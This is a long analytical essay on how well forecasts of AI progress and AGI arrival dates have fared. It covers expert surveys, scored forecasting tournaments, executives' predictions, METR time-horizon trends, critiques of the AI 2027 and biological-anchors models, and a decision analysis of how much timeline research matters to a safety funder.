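The survey's biggest jump came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suggests that respondents were learning from new evidence. But the 2023 round also invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may reflect who answered. The survey results can't separate these explanations. An older poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported a median of about 2040–2050, though it used a looser definition of high-level machine intelligence. Across the surveys, the median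 forecast moved from the 2040s to 2061 and then back.

Changes in the forecasts for full automation of labour are harder to explain as learning. The median date was about 2138 in 2016 (122 years away), 2164 in 2022, as Sarma and colleagues note, 2116 a year later and 2098 in the latest round. Researchers probably did not learn between 2016 and 2022 that automation was 26 years further off, and then within a year that it was 48 years closer. The full automation curve is so flat that small changes in probability move the median by many years, which probably explains much of the swing.

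The uncertainty within a single round is also larger than the change between rounds. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests summarising the combined answers about tasks and occupations as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a gap of 55 years.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

Only short-range forecasts have been scored properly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about risks to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of them were about AI results on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

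| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, which yields a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. However, the four errors are not independent, because all of them involve language models improving faster than people expected, and anyone who failed to foresee that would have been wrong on most such questions.

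The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the result. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat two crude rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

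Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a different result. It compares the median answers of 421 survey respondents with what had happened by the end of 2025. The group was unusual in that most were junior people in AI and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
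| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name computers or technological advancement as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. People who expected rapid progress still predicted only about half the actual revenue, and they overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

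Respondents to the same survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the average Brier score for these medians is about 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

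The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 median discussed earlier. It surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public predicted much slower progress than occurred, experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. One of his measures is the 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

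| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
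| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd's own benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He blames two mistakes. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall partway back to the older trend, and it did not. He also failed to appreciate that on the curve these benchmarks tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

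The table may overstate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd was writing in October 2026, and most of these questions run to the end of the year. A forecast of "3 hours by December" can be proved too low in April, but it can't be proved too high until December. Any check made before the deadline is therefore biased toward finding underestimates. Similarly, in August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions for the year and counted one, which set a limit on how well AI would play Pokémon, as already falsified because AI models had since finished two of the games.

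Epoch AI scored the survey for 2025 after the year was over, so it does not have this problem, but its result is milder. The 2022 tournament supports Todd's view of the superforecasters more strongly, and the largest benchmark misses he cites were far too big for a few remaining months to reverse.

### The mathematics forecasts

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In the next survey, the median date was about 2054, according to Todd. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. Todd himself gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

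In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and Todd says validation could take several years, so the forecasts cannot be scored yet. He adds that AI has since solved hundreds of other open problems, though that too is largely OpenAI's claim. If the solution holds up, the survey's median forecast, made less than two years before the announcement, was about 28 years too late.

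Armstrong and Sotala gave a famous mathematical problem as their example of something nobody could forecast, and on this evidence they were right. The error, though, was in the opposite direction from Simon's. Uncertainty about when an insight will come is a reason to include both earlier and later dates in a forecast, though sceptics who cite it usually add only later ones.

### What company leaders predicted

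Executives, by contrast, have mostly predicted arrival too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. By the end of 2025, there was no AI that most observers would describe that way.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a review by the anonymous website Intelligibberish and a weak source, says that this had not happened by September 2025. Amodei later put the figure at 70–80% for Anthropic, counting all code written with AI's help, while Google reported over 30% and Microsoft around 20–30%. *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report by Anthropic, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic was then close to Amodei's number for its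 own code, fourteen months after the forecast, but he had not limited the forecast to Anthropic.

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever a company leader expects in six months will take six to eighteen months. Amodei's forecast fits this fairly well if it was about Anthropic alone. The rule comes from claims about the near future, though. Multiplying "AGI in five years" by the same factor of one to three gives five to fifteen years, but there is no record of how executives' five-year forecasts turn out.

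Other statements are too vague to score as right or wrong. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing, "In 2025, we may see the first AI agents join the workforce." Because he wrote "may", the statement would not be false even if no agents joined the workforce that year.

The annual State of AI Report is more careful. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition marks them. Of 69 so far, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This is good practice, but the publishers mark their own predictions. The 48% hit rate also means little unless readers know how likely each prediction was, because the same rate would be excellent for long shots and very poor for near-certainties.

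Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts of the period, and cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something the scenario puts at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

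That is a good result for a document that many people dismissed as science fiction, but it covers only the easier part of the forecast. The scenario's most dramatic events are still to come, and they depend on AI systems greatly speeding up AI research. An estimate of the scenario's pace so far can't show whether that will happen.

### From benchmarks to an AGI date

Forecasting benchmark results meets many of the conditions for good expert judgement that Armstrong and Sotala list. The questions repeat, forecasters learn the answers within a year or two, and they have a trend to extend. Forecasting when AGI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions, so people who are good at predicting benchmark results may not be good at predicting AGI's arrival.

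The evidence so far suggests that short-range accuracy carries over poorly to long-range forecasts. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risks, including those from AI. Those views were about catastrophe rather than AGI's date, but they are also long-range judgements with no feedback.

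Lifland, of *AI 2027*, has put his median for AGI at around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, they disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what the scores mean. Erdil could predict benchmark scores perfectly and still think that an AI with high scores is very far from being able to do the work of a real economy.

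Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change the odds between two such views:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{early AGI})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{late AGI})}.$$

If a benchmark result had a 40% chance under both views, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however impressive the result. If it had a 60% chance under the early view and a 20% chance under the late view, the odds in favor of the early view triple, and a reader who began at even odds should now give the early view a 75% chance of being right.

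The recent record counts against some late dates for AGI but not others. People who expected AGI late because they thought benchmark progress would be slow have lost that reason and should move their forecasts earlier. Superforecasters did especially badly on these questions, which weakens the case for deferring to them about AI. But people who expected high scores and little economic change have also been right about some things. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

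AI revenue is harder for that person to explain, because customers do not pay for benchmark scores. Revenue exceeded the forecasts in Epoch AI's survey, on LEAP and in *AI 2027*. But it may grow quickly while AI helps with only a small part of most people's work, and no one has shown how much revenue corresponds to AGI.

Some forecasts about AGI will eventually be scored directly. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' will be 0.83. If he doesn't, both scores will be close to 0, which is perfect.

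## Testing the method behind a date

The record can't yet show which forecast of AGI's date is right, so a reader who wants to judge one has to look at how the forecaster reached it. Some people think this is wasted effort because no method works over decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) call this view radical scepticism in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The sceptics argue that human affairs behave like the weather, where some errors too small to measure today grow until the forecast is worthless, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

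AGI forecasters also lack repeated cases and quick feedback, a problem Armstrong and Sotala raised. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting, while superforecasters have that skill but don't know the technology as well. No evidence shows how much weight each group's forecasts deserve.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

The obvious way to answer the sceptics is to collect old long-range forecasts and check how accurate they were. Muehlhauser (2019) tried this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He searched for existing evaluations and commissioned a new one, but mostly learned why long-range forecasts are so difficult to evaluate.

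Some old forecasts were precise enough to score. A 1972 forecast, for example, put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were too vague to score, including a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but if the machine also had to hold a conversation, the forecast was wrong.

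Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecaster predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources gave populations for other years, so the people checking the forecast had to guess. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Without comparing their forecasts with the predictions of a simple rule, nobody can tell whether successful forecasters were skilful or had picked easy questions. As far as Muehlhauser could find, the people behind the best-known long-range studies never checked their forecasts afterwards, so they probably had less incentive to be accurate.

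AGI forecasters have fixed some of these problems. Metaculus users give probabilities against written criteria, but their forecasts can still be scored against only one event, the arrival of AGI.

Muehlhauser found that hardly anyone had measured whether long-range forecasting works, so none of this is evidence that it fails. He also corrects the popular claim that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's earlier research fell to chance after five years. It fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. Tetlock's later and better-known Good Judgment Project provides little evidence about long-range forecasting, because most of its questions were about events only one to six months ahead.

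### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Tetlock already had forecasts that could provide a better test. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked specialists and educated non-specialists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

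He had chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance of being right. Tetlock and colleagues compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who can't name the day a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how quickly the risk grows, given the slope and the soil.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
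| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-specialists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score from always stating the overall frequency of change | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists did much better than non-specialists, and not simply because they predicted proliferation more often. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

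Some people could forecast one kind of political change 25 years ahead, so the strongest form of scepticism is wrong. But the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 took part in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so people had to round small risks up or down, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked fairly easy questions in a calm period of history.

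Forecasting AGI also differs from forecasting nuclear proliferation. By 1988 several countries had built nuclear weapons, so specialists knew what a weapons programme looked like from the outside. A closer comparison is a question Tetlock added in 1997, about whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which nobody had done since 1945. The proliferation specialists gave it an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave it 18%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better.

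Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the answers as if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years. The specialists' Brier score became 0.85 and the non-specialists' 0.73, so the specialists, who had the better real record, would have looked worse. This is bound to happen whenever an unprecedented event occurs that experts had considered less likely than other people did. Someone who gives AGI a very low chance will get excellent scores every year until it arrives, and no one can tell from those scores whether the chance was too low.

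The two groups' estimates of the chance of nuclear war were almost the same (29% and 30% for the next 50 years, 40% and 42% for the next 100), so knowing who had been more accurate did not help in choosing between them.

The study does suggest a useful check on any AGI forecast. If the risk of an event stays constant, and its chance in one period is $f$, the chance that it happens within $T$ periods is

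$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

A 20% chance within five years therefore becomes 67% within 25. Most participants raised their estimates by less than this when the period got longer, which Tetlock and colleagues attribute partly to anchoring on the first number. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance by 2031 and a 30% chance by 2051, their estimates imply that, if it has not arrived by 2031, it has only a 12.5% chance of arriving in the following twenty years (10 points out of the remaining 80). That can be a sensible view, for example if they think that current methods will either work soon or not at all. Without such a reason, they have probably failed to adjust their estimate enough for the longer period.

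### Counting the failed years

The simplest method for forecasting when AGI will arrive uses only how long people have been trying to build it. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated each year of research as a trial that might have produced AGI, and lowered the estimated chance of success after each failure. In the earlier example, the chance stayed at 3.4% a year even after decades of failure.

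Suppose the chance of success in the first year was $1/a$. After $n$ failed years, the chance for the next year is $1/(a+n)$. The chance of failing for another $m$ years in a row is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

$$\frac{a+n-1}{a+n}\times\frac{a+n}{a+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{a+n+m-2}{a+n+m-1}=\frac{a+n-1}{a+n+m-1}.$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within $m$ years:

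$$\frac{m}{a+n+m-1}.$$

One input is the number of years without AGI, which is 71 if we count from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 through 2026 and assume AGI does not arrive in 2026. The only other input is the probability assigned to AGI arriving in the first year.

| Assumed chance in 1956 | Chance in the next ten years | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 2396 |
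| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 2196 |
| 1 in 2 | 12.2% | 2098 |

The last row is Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Its estimate is far too high for 1956, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumption. The medians in the first two rows differ by 200 years, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

The starting date matters less. If the count begins in 2012, around the time neural networks began to dominate AI research, there are 15 failures, and a first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 8.1% for the next ten years instead of 5.6%. Changing the definition of a trial has a much larger effect. If we count research effort instead of years, and expect the next decade to contain as much of it as the previous 71 years did, the next decade counts as 71 average years, and the same formula gives 71/241, or 29%.

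This method's weakness is that it would give the same answer if AI had made no progress since 1956. It is still a useful starting point, because it shows how strong the other evidence must be to support a forecast. A chance of 5.6% is odds of 1 to 17. By Bayes' rule, anyone who accepts that starting point and thinks AGI is as likely as not within ten years must believe that today's evidence is 17 times more probable if AGI is that close than if it isn't. From the 1-in-300 row, the figure is 37. Given what AI systems can now do, 17 is not absurd, but a forecaster should be able to explain where it comes from.

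### Extending a trend

Trend forecasters use the evidence that a count of failed years leaves out. They currently favour the time horizon, a measure from METR, which tests AI systems. METR's headline figure uses a success rate of 50%, not the 80% in Todd's comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026.

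A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{2000}{16}\right)\approx 7$$

doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Progress has been faster recently, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months. The table applies both rates to three possible finish lines. Its last row starts from the 80% horizon of three hours that Todd reports for April 2026.

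| Finish line | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year, half the time | 28 months (July 2028) | 45 months (December 2029) |
| Three work-years, half the time | 34 months (January 2029) | 55 months (October 2030) |
| One work-year, four times out of five | 38 months (mid-2029) | 60 months (spring 2031) |

Errors in the starting point have little effect on the forecast dates. If the true horizon in March was 8 hours instead of 16, every date at the faster rate would be four months later. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would delay the work-year horizon by about six weeks.

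The doubling time matters much more, because any error in it repeats seven times. Both rates come from measurements, and choosing between them means judging whether the recent acceleration will last. Sarma and colleagues wrote early in 2026 that, on the older trend, AI agents could complete week-long projects by the late 2020s. Within months of their report, progress was ahead of that trend. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, even the slower rate reaches a 40-hour week around the end of that year.

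METR itself warns against trusting readings above 16 hours with its current set of tasks. To see why, consider the kind of curve it fits to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Locating $h$ requires plenty of tasks on both sides of it. Once a system passes most of the tasks METR has, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones.

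A rough calculation suggests that a test of 25 eight-hour tasks could barely detect a doubling of a system's 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours give a $\beta$ of about 0.83. With that $\beta$, a system with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on 64% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon on 76%. The expected results are therefore 16 and 19 successes out of 25, but luck alone commonly moves the count by two or three. Longer tasks would help, but timing one person on a single 200-hour task takes five weeks of full-time work.

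A more serious difficulty is that METR's tasks are mostly about software, with clear goals and results that can be scored. A system could complete year-long programming projects and still be unable to run a hospital ward or negotiate a contract. It would also not meet the definition of HLMI, which includes physical work. Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a year-long project.

Performance on benchmark tasks may not carry over even to ordinary programming. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, while believing that the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it does not show how useful AI is to programmers now, but it suggests that benchmark scores and users' impressions can both be inaccurate measures of practical value.

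The trend might also change. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that sometime between 2026 and 2032, AI companies will use up the stock of good public text written by people, and it is unclear how well synthetic data can replace it. Extrapolating the trend can't predict a plateau caused by such a shortage, or a breakthrough that speeds up progress.

### The argument over the *AI 2027* model

Eli Lifland and colleagues published a timelines model alongside *AI 2027* to support its dates. The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI well short of AGI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmer faster and more cheaply. Part of the model extends METR's trend, but Lifland and colleagues gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take about 10% less time than the one before.

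In June 2025 a forum writer known as titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about this curve. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, then all the doublings together take

$$d+0.9d+0.81d+\cdots=\frac{d}{1-0.9}=10d.$$

If the first doubling starts in March 2026 and takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into the 40 months to July 2029. By then, AI would have reached every possible horizon, including that of a task that takes a person a million years.

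The curve also makes current ability almost irrelevant, as can be seen by changing the starting point:

| Starting horizon | Time to a work-year, constant four-month doublings | Time to a work-year, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 28 months | 21 months |
| 15 minutes | 52 months | 30 months |

AI reached a 15-minute horizon years ago. On the accelerating curve, starting there instead of at 16 hours delays the forecast date by only nine months. In a model like this, the date depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve and only slightly on the measurements, and titotal thought that Lifland and colleagues had given little justification for the shape.

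There are reasons to expect some acceleration. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, while going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires many. AI systems may also help to build their successors. Doubling times measured since the critique have also fallen well below the long-run average. But a single jump to a faster constant rate would fit these measurements about as well as continued acceleration, and would put the work-year at 28 months instead of 21.

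Lifland and colleagues replied that an explicit model, even a flawed one, is better than an unexplained number. This seems a good reason to publish the model, since titotal could find the problem only by examining the equations, and a person who says "2030" on a hunch offers nothing similar to examine. But it is a poor reason to believe the date, because the likelihood of the accelerating curve is still a hunch, and readers will find it harder to spot inside a simulation.

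### Comparing computers with brains

Other forecasters start from the human brain, the one general intelligence we know of. The most influential example is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much computation the brain uses, then used that to estimate how much it might take to train a machine with comparable abilities. Finally, she projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the size of companies' budgets to estimate when somebody could afford the training.

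Strictly, Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in a 2022 update. Sarma and colleagues cite a later analysis that put newer data into models of this kind and got about 2030. The central date has moved twenty years earlier in about five years, though the basic idea hasn't changed.

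The least certain input is the brain. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of its computing power differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what researchers measure. Suppose the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than the forecaster assumed. The computation that companies use to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, the delay is

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 5}\approx 4.3\text{ years}.$$

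If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same mistake would make the date wrong by about twenty years. So our ignorance of the brain matters more the sooner companies stop increasing their spending. They can't increase it forever, since fivefold growth each year for a decade would multiply the total by almost ten million.

Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report in 2022, argued that the forecast may depend mostly on how much of the brain's activity one considers relevant to intelligence. People who start with different views on this may work through the entire calculation and still disagree. Sarma and colleagues add that no independent team has systematically tried to reproduce Cotra's model or find where it fails.

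Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, made a more basic objection in a 2021 essay that called biological comparisons "the trick that never works". He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses depends on the particular design that evolution produced. Engineers will use a different design, which could need far more computation or far less. Similarly, nobody in 1890 could have predicted when people would fly by measuring how much energy a pigeon uses. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a comparison between computers and brains to forecast that machines would match people by about 2010.

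Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report by arguing that its method can set limits on the date even if it can't find the date itself. If even a very wasteful way of training an AI will become affordable within a few decades, it is harder to insist that AGI must be centuries away. This is a reasonable use of the model, but it doesn't justify the median date that made the report famous. Yudkowsky avoids naming years, and his objection doesn't favour late dates. If the brain is a bad guide to how much computation AGI needs, the true amount could be above or below Cotra's estimate.

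### RAND's rating of the signals

Sarma and colleagues trust the inputs to these methods more than the dates that come out. Their RAND report rates six signals:

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AGI needs computing power, but computing power may not be enough |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong, and bubbles happen |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the people answering are not a neutral sample |
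| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail if designs or training methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves as its developers add data and computing power. They have held over a very wide range, but they predict how well a model does on its training objective, and it is unclear how that relates to general intelligence.

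Some of the ratings look generous, given that they are meant to reflect how independent the signals are. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the companies investing most in AI also make the boldest claims about AGI, so their spending does not independently confirm what their executives say. Some companies may be spending mainly because they fear a rival will build AGI first. Forecasters also belong to overlapping social circles, so they can easily share the same mistakes. When surveys, markets and models all shift toward earlier dates, part of the agreement may come from people reading one another.

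Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and the researchers who directed them say they removed invented references and overconfident statements, but at least one error remained. To show how hard AGI is to forecast, the report quotes Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Katja Grace had traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column ten years earlier. The report also cites Armstrong and Sotala's paper to support its low rating for specific dates, though the wide scatter of the predicted dates is enough to support that rating without the mistaken finding.

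## Deciding whether the date matters to a plan

Specific dates for AGI are unreliable, but people still have to make choices that depend on them. Suppose a foundation has enough money for one AI safety project. It could pay engineers to scale up the best existing safety methods, which would help soon but go out of date. Or it could fund doctoral students, who would achieve little at first and much more later on. The foundation's staff score each project by how much good they think it would do:

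| Option | Value if AGI comes early | Value if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| A: scale up existing methods | 100 | 20 |
| B: train doctoral students | 10 | 80 |

If $p$ is the chance that AGI comes early, the expected values are

$$A = 100p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 80p,$$

$$B = 10p + 80(1-p) = 80 - 70p.$$

They are equal when $p$ is 40%, where each is worth 52. Above 40% the foundation should choose A, and below it B.

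If a forecaster persuades the staff to raise their probability from 10% to 30%, the probability triples, but what they should do stays the same. A smaller revision, from 35% to 45%, switches the choice from B to A. If they stayed with B at 45%, they would give up 7.5 points (48.5 instead of 56).

The foundation still has to spend the money on something, so it can't avoid making an assumption about the date by refusing to forecast. If the staff fund doctoral students on the grounds that nobody can know the date, they are acting as if the chance of early AGI were below 40%, perhaps without having discussed it. Writing the assumption down lets people disagree with it. The forecast can be very rough, since the staff only need to judge whether the chance is above or below 40%.

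One way to choose without using probabilities is to pick the option with the least bad worst case. Here that is A, because its worst score is 20 and B's is 10. But this rule ignores how likely early AGI is, so it would still favor A if the chance were 1%, when A's expected score is about 21 and B's is about 79.

### Adding an option that works either way

Now suppose the foundation could instead fund a team that tests AI systems for the government, and that this would be worth 60 whether AGI came early or late. This option is robust, meaning it does acceptably well in either case. It beats B when $p$ is above 2/7 (about 29%) and A when $p$ is below 50%.

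The move from 35% to 45% no longer matters, because the testing team is the best choice at both. The move from 10% to 30% now matters, but a foundation that ignored it would lose only one point, because at 30% the testing team is worth 60 and B is worth 59.

A robust option also lowers the value of finding out when AGI will arrive. At 40%, a foundation that could learn the answer before choosing would pick A if AGI were coming early and B if it were coming late, for an average of

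$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 80 = 88.$$

Having the testing team raises the value of the best choice available without knowing the answer from 52 to 60, so it lowers the value of learning the answer from 36 to 28.

No real study will settle the date, so it is more useful to ask how much a modestly better forecast is worth. The lower two rows of this table describe studies that are equally likely to raise or lower the foundation's 40%.

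| What the study does to the 40% | Value without the robust option | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Settles whether AGI comes early | 36 | 28 |
| Moves it to 25% or 55% | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Moves it to 35% or 45% | 3.75 | 0 |

Having the robust option reduces the value of certainty by less than a quarter, but it reduces the value of the middle study by more than two-thirds and the value of the last one to zero. Most forecasting research changes estimates by about as much as the last study does. The case for doing more of it therefore depends heavily on whether robust options exist and how good they are. If the testing team were worth 50 either way, it would not be the best choice at any probability.

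### The case against more forecasting

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, thought there were many good robust options. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), he argued that forecasting AGI's date had been worthwhile at first but had already delivered most of its benefits. Early surveys and reports had shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility. By 2022 there was plenty of evidence for that, and slightly better evidence of the same type was unlikely to persuade anyone still unconvinced.

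He also thought that most of the necessary work did not depend on the date. AI companies needed better ways to assess the risks of their systems and to coordinate with each other, governments needed competent staff and serious regulation, and researchers needed to do basic work on safety. He accepted that AGI in one year and AGI in a hundred years would call for different plans, but thought the plans would differ little across the range of dates that reasonable people argued about.

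His most interesting evidence came from his own job. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. Their forecast was right, but it didn't help them prepare much. They still had to study the risks of each system once it existed, including some that he thought no one could have foreseen. They also had to coordinate with other organisations and persuade people who had paid no attention to the earlier forecasts.

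Brundage connected this to a problem described by David Collingridge. When a technology is new, governments know too little about it to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, the technology is harder to change. Collingridge's answer was to act in small, reversible steps. Brundage thought that using forecasts to gather the information earlier would help only a little. A regulator can learn from a forecast that a capability is coming without learning how people will misuse it.

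His experience at OpenAI is good evidence that an accurate forecast can be of little use, but it is less clear why this one was. Some of the reasons he gave, like unforeseeable risks, would apply even if everyone had believed the forecast. But he also said that many people had ignored it, which is a reason to make forecasts more convincing rather than to stop making them.

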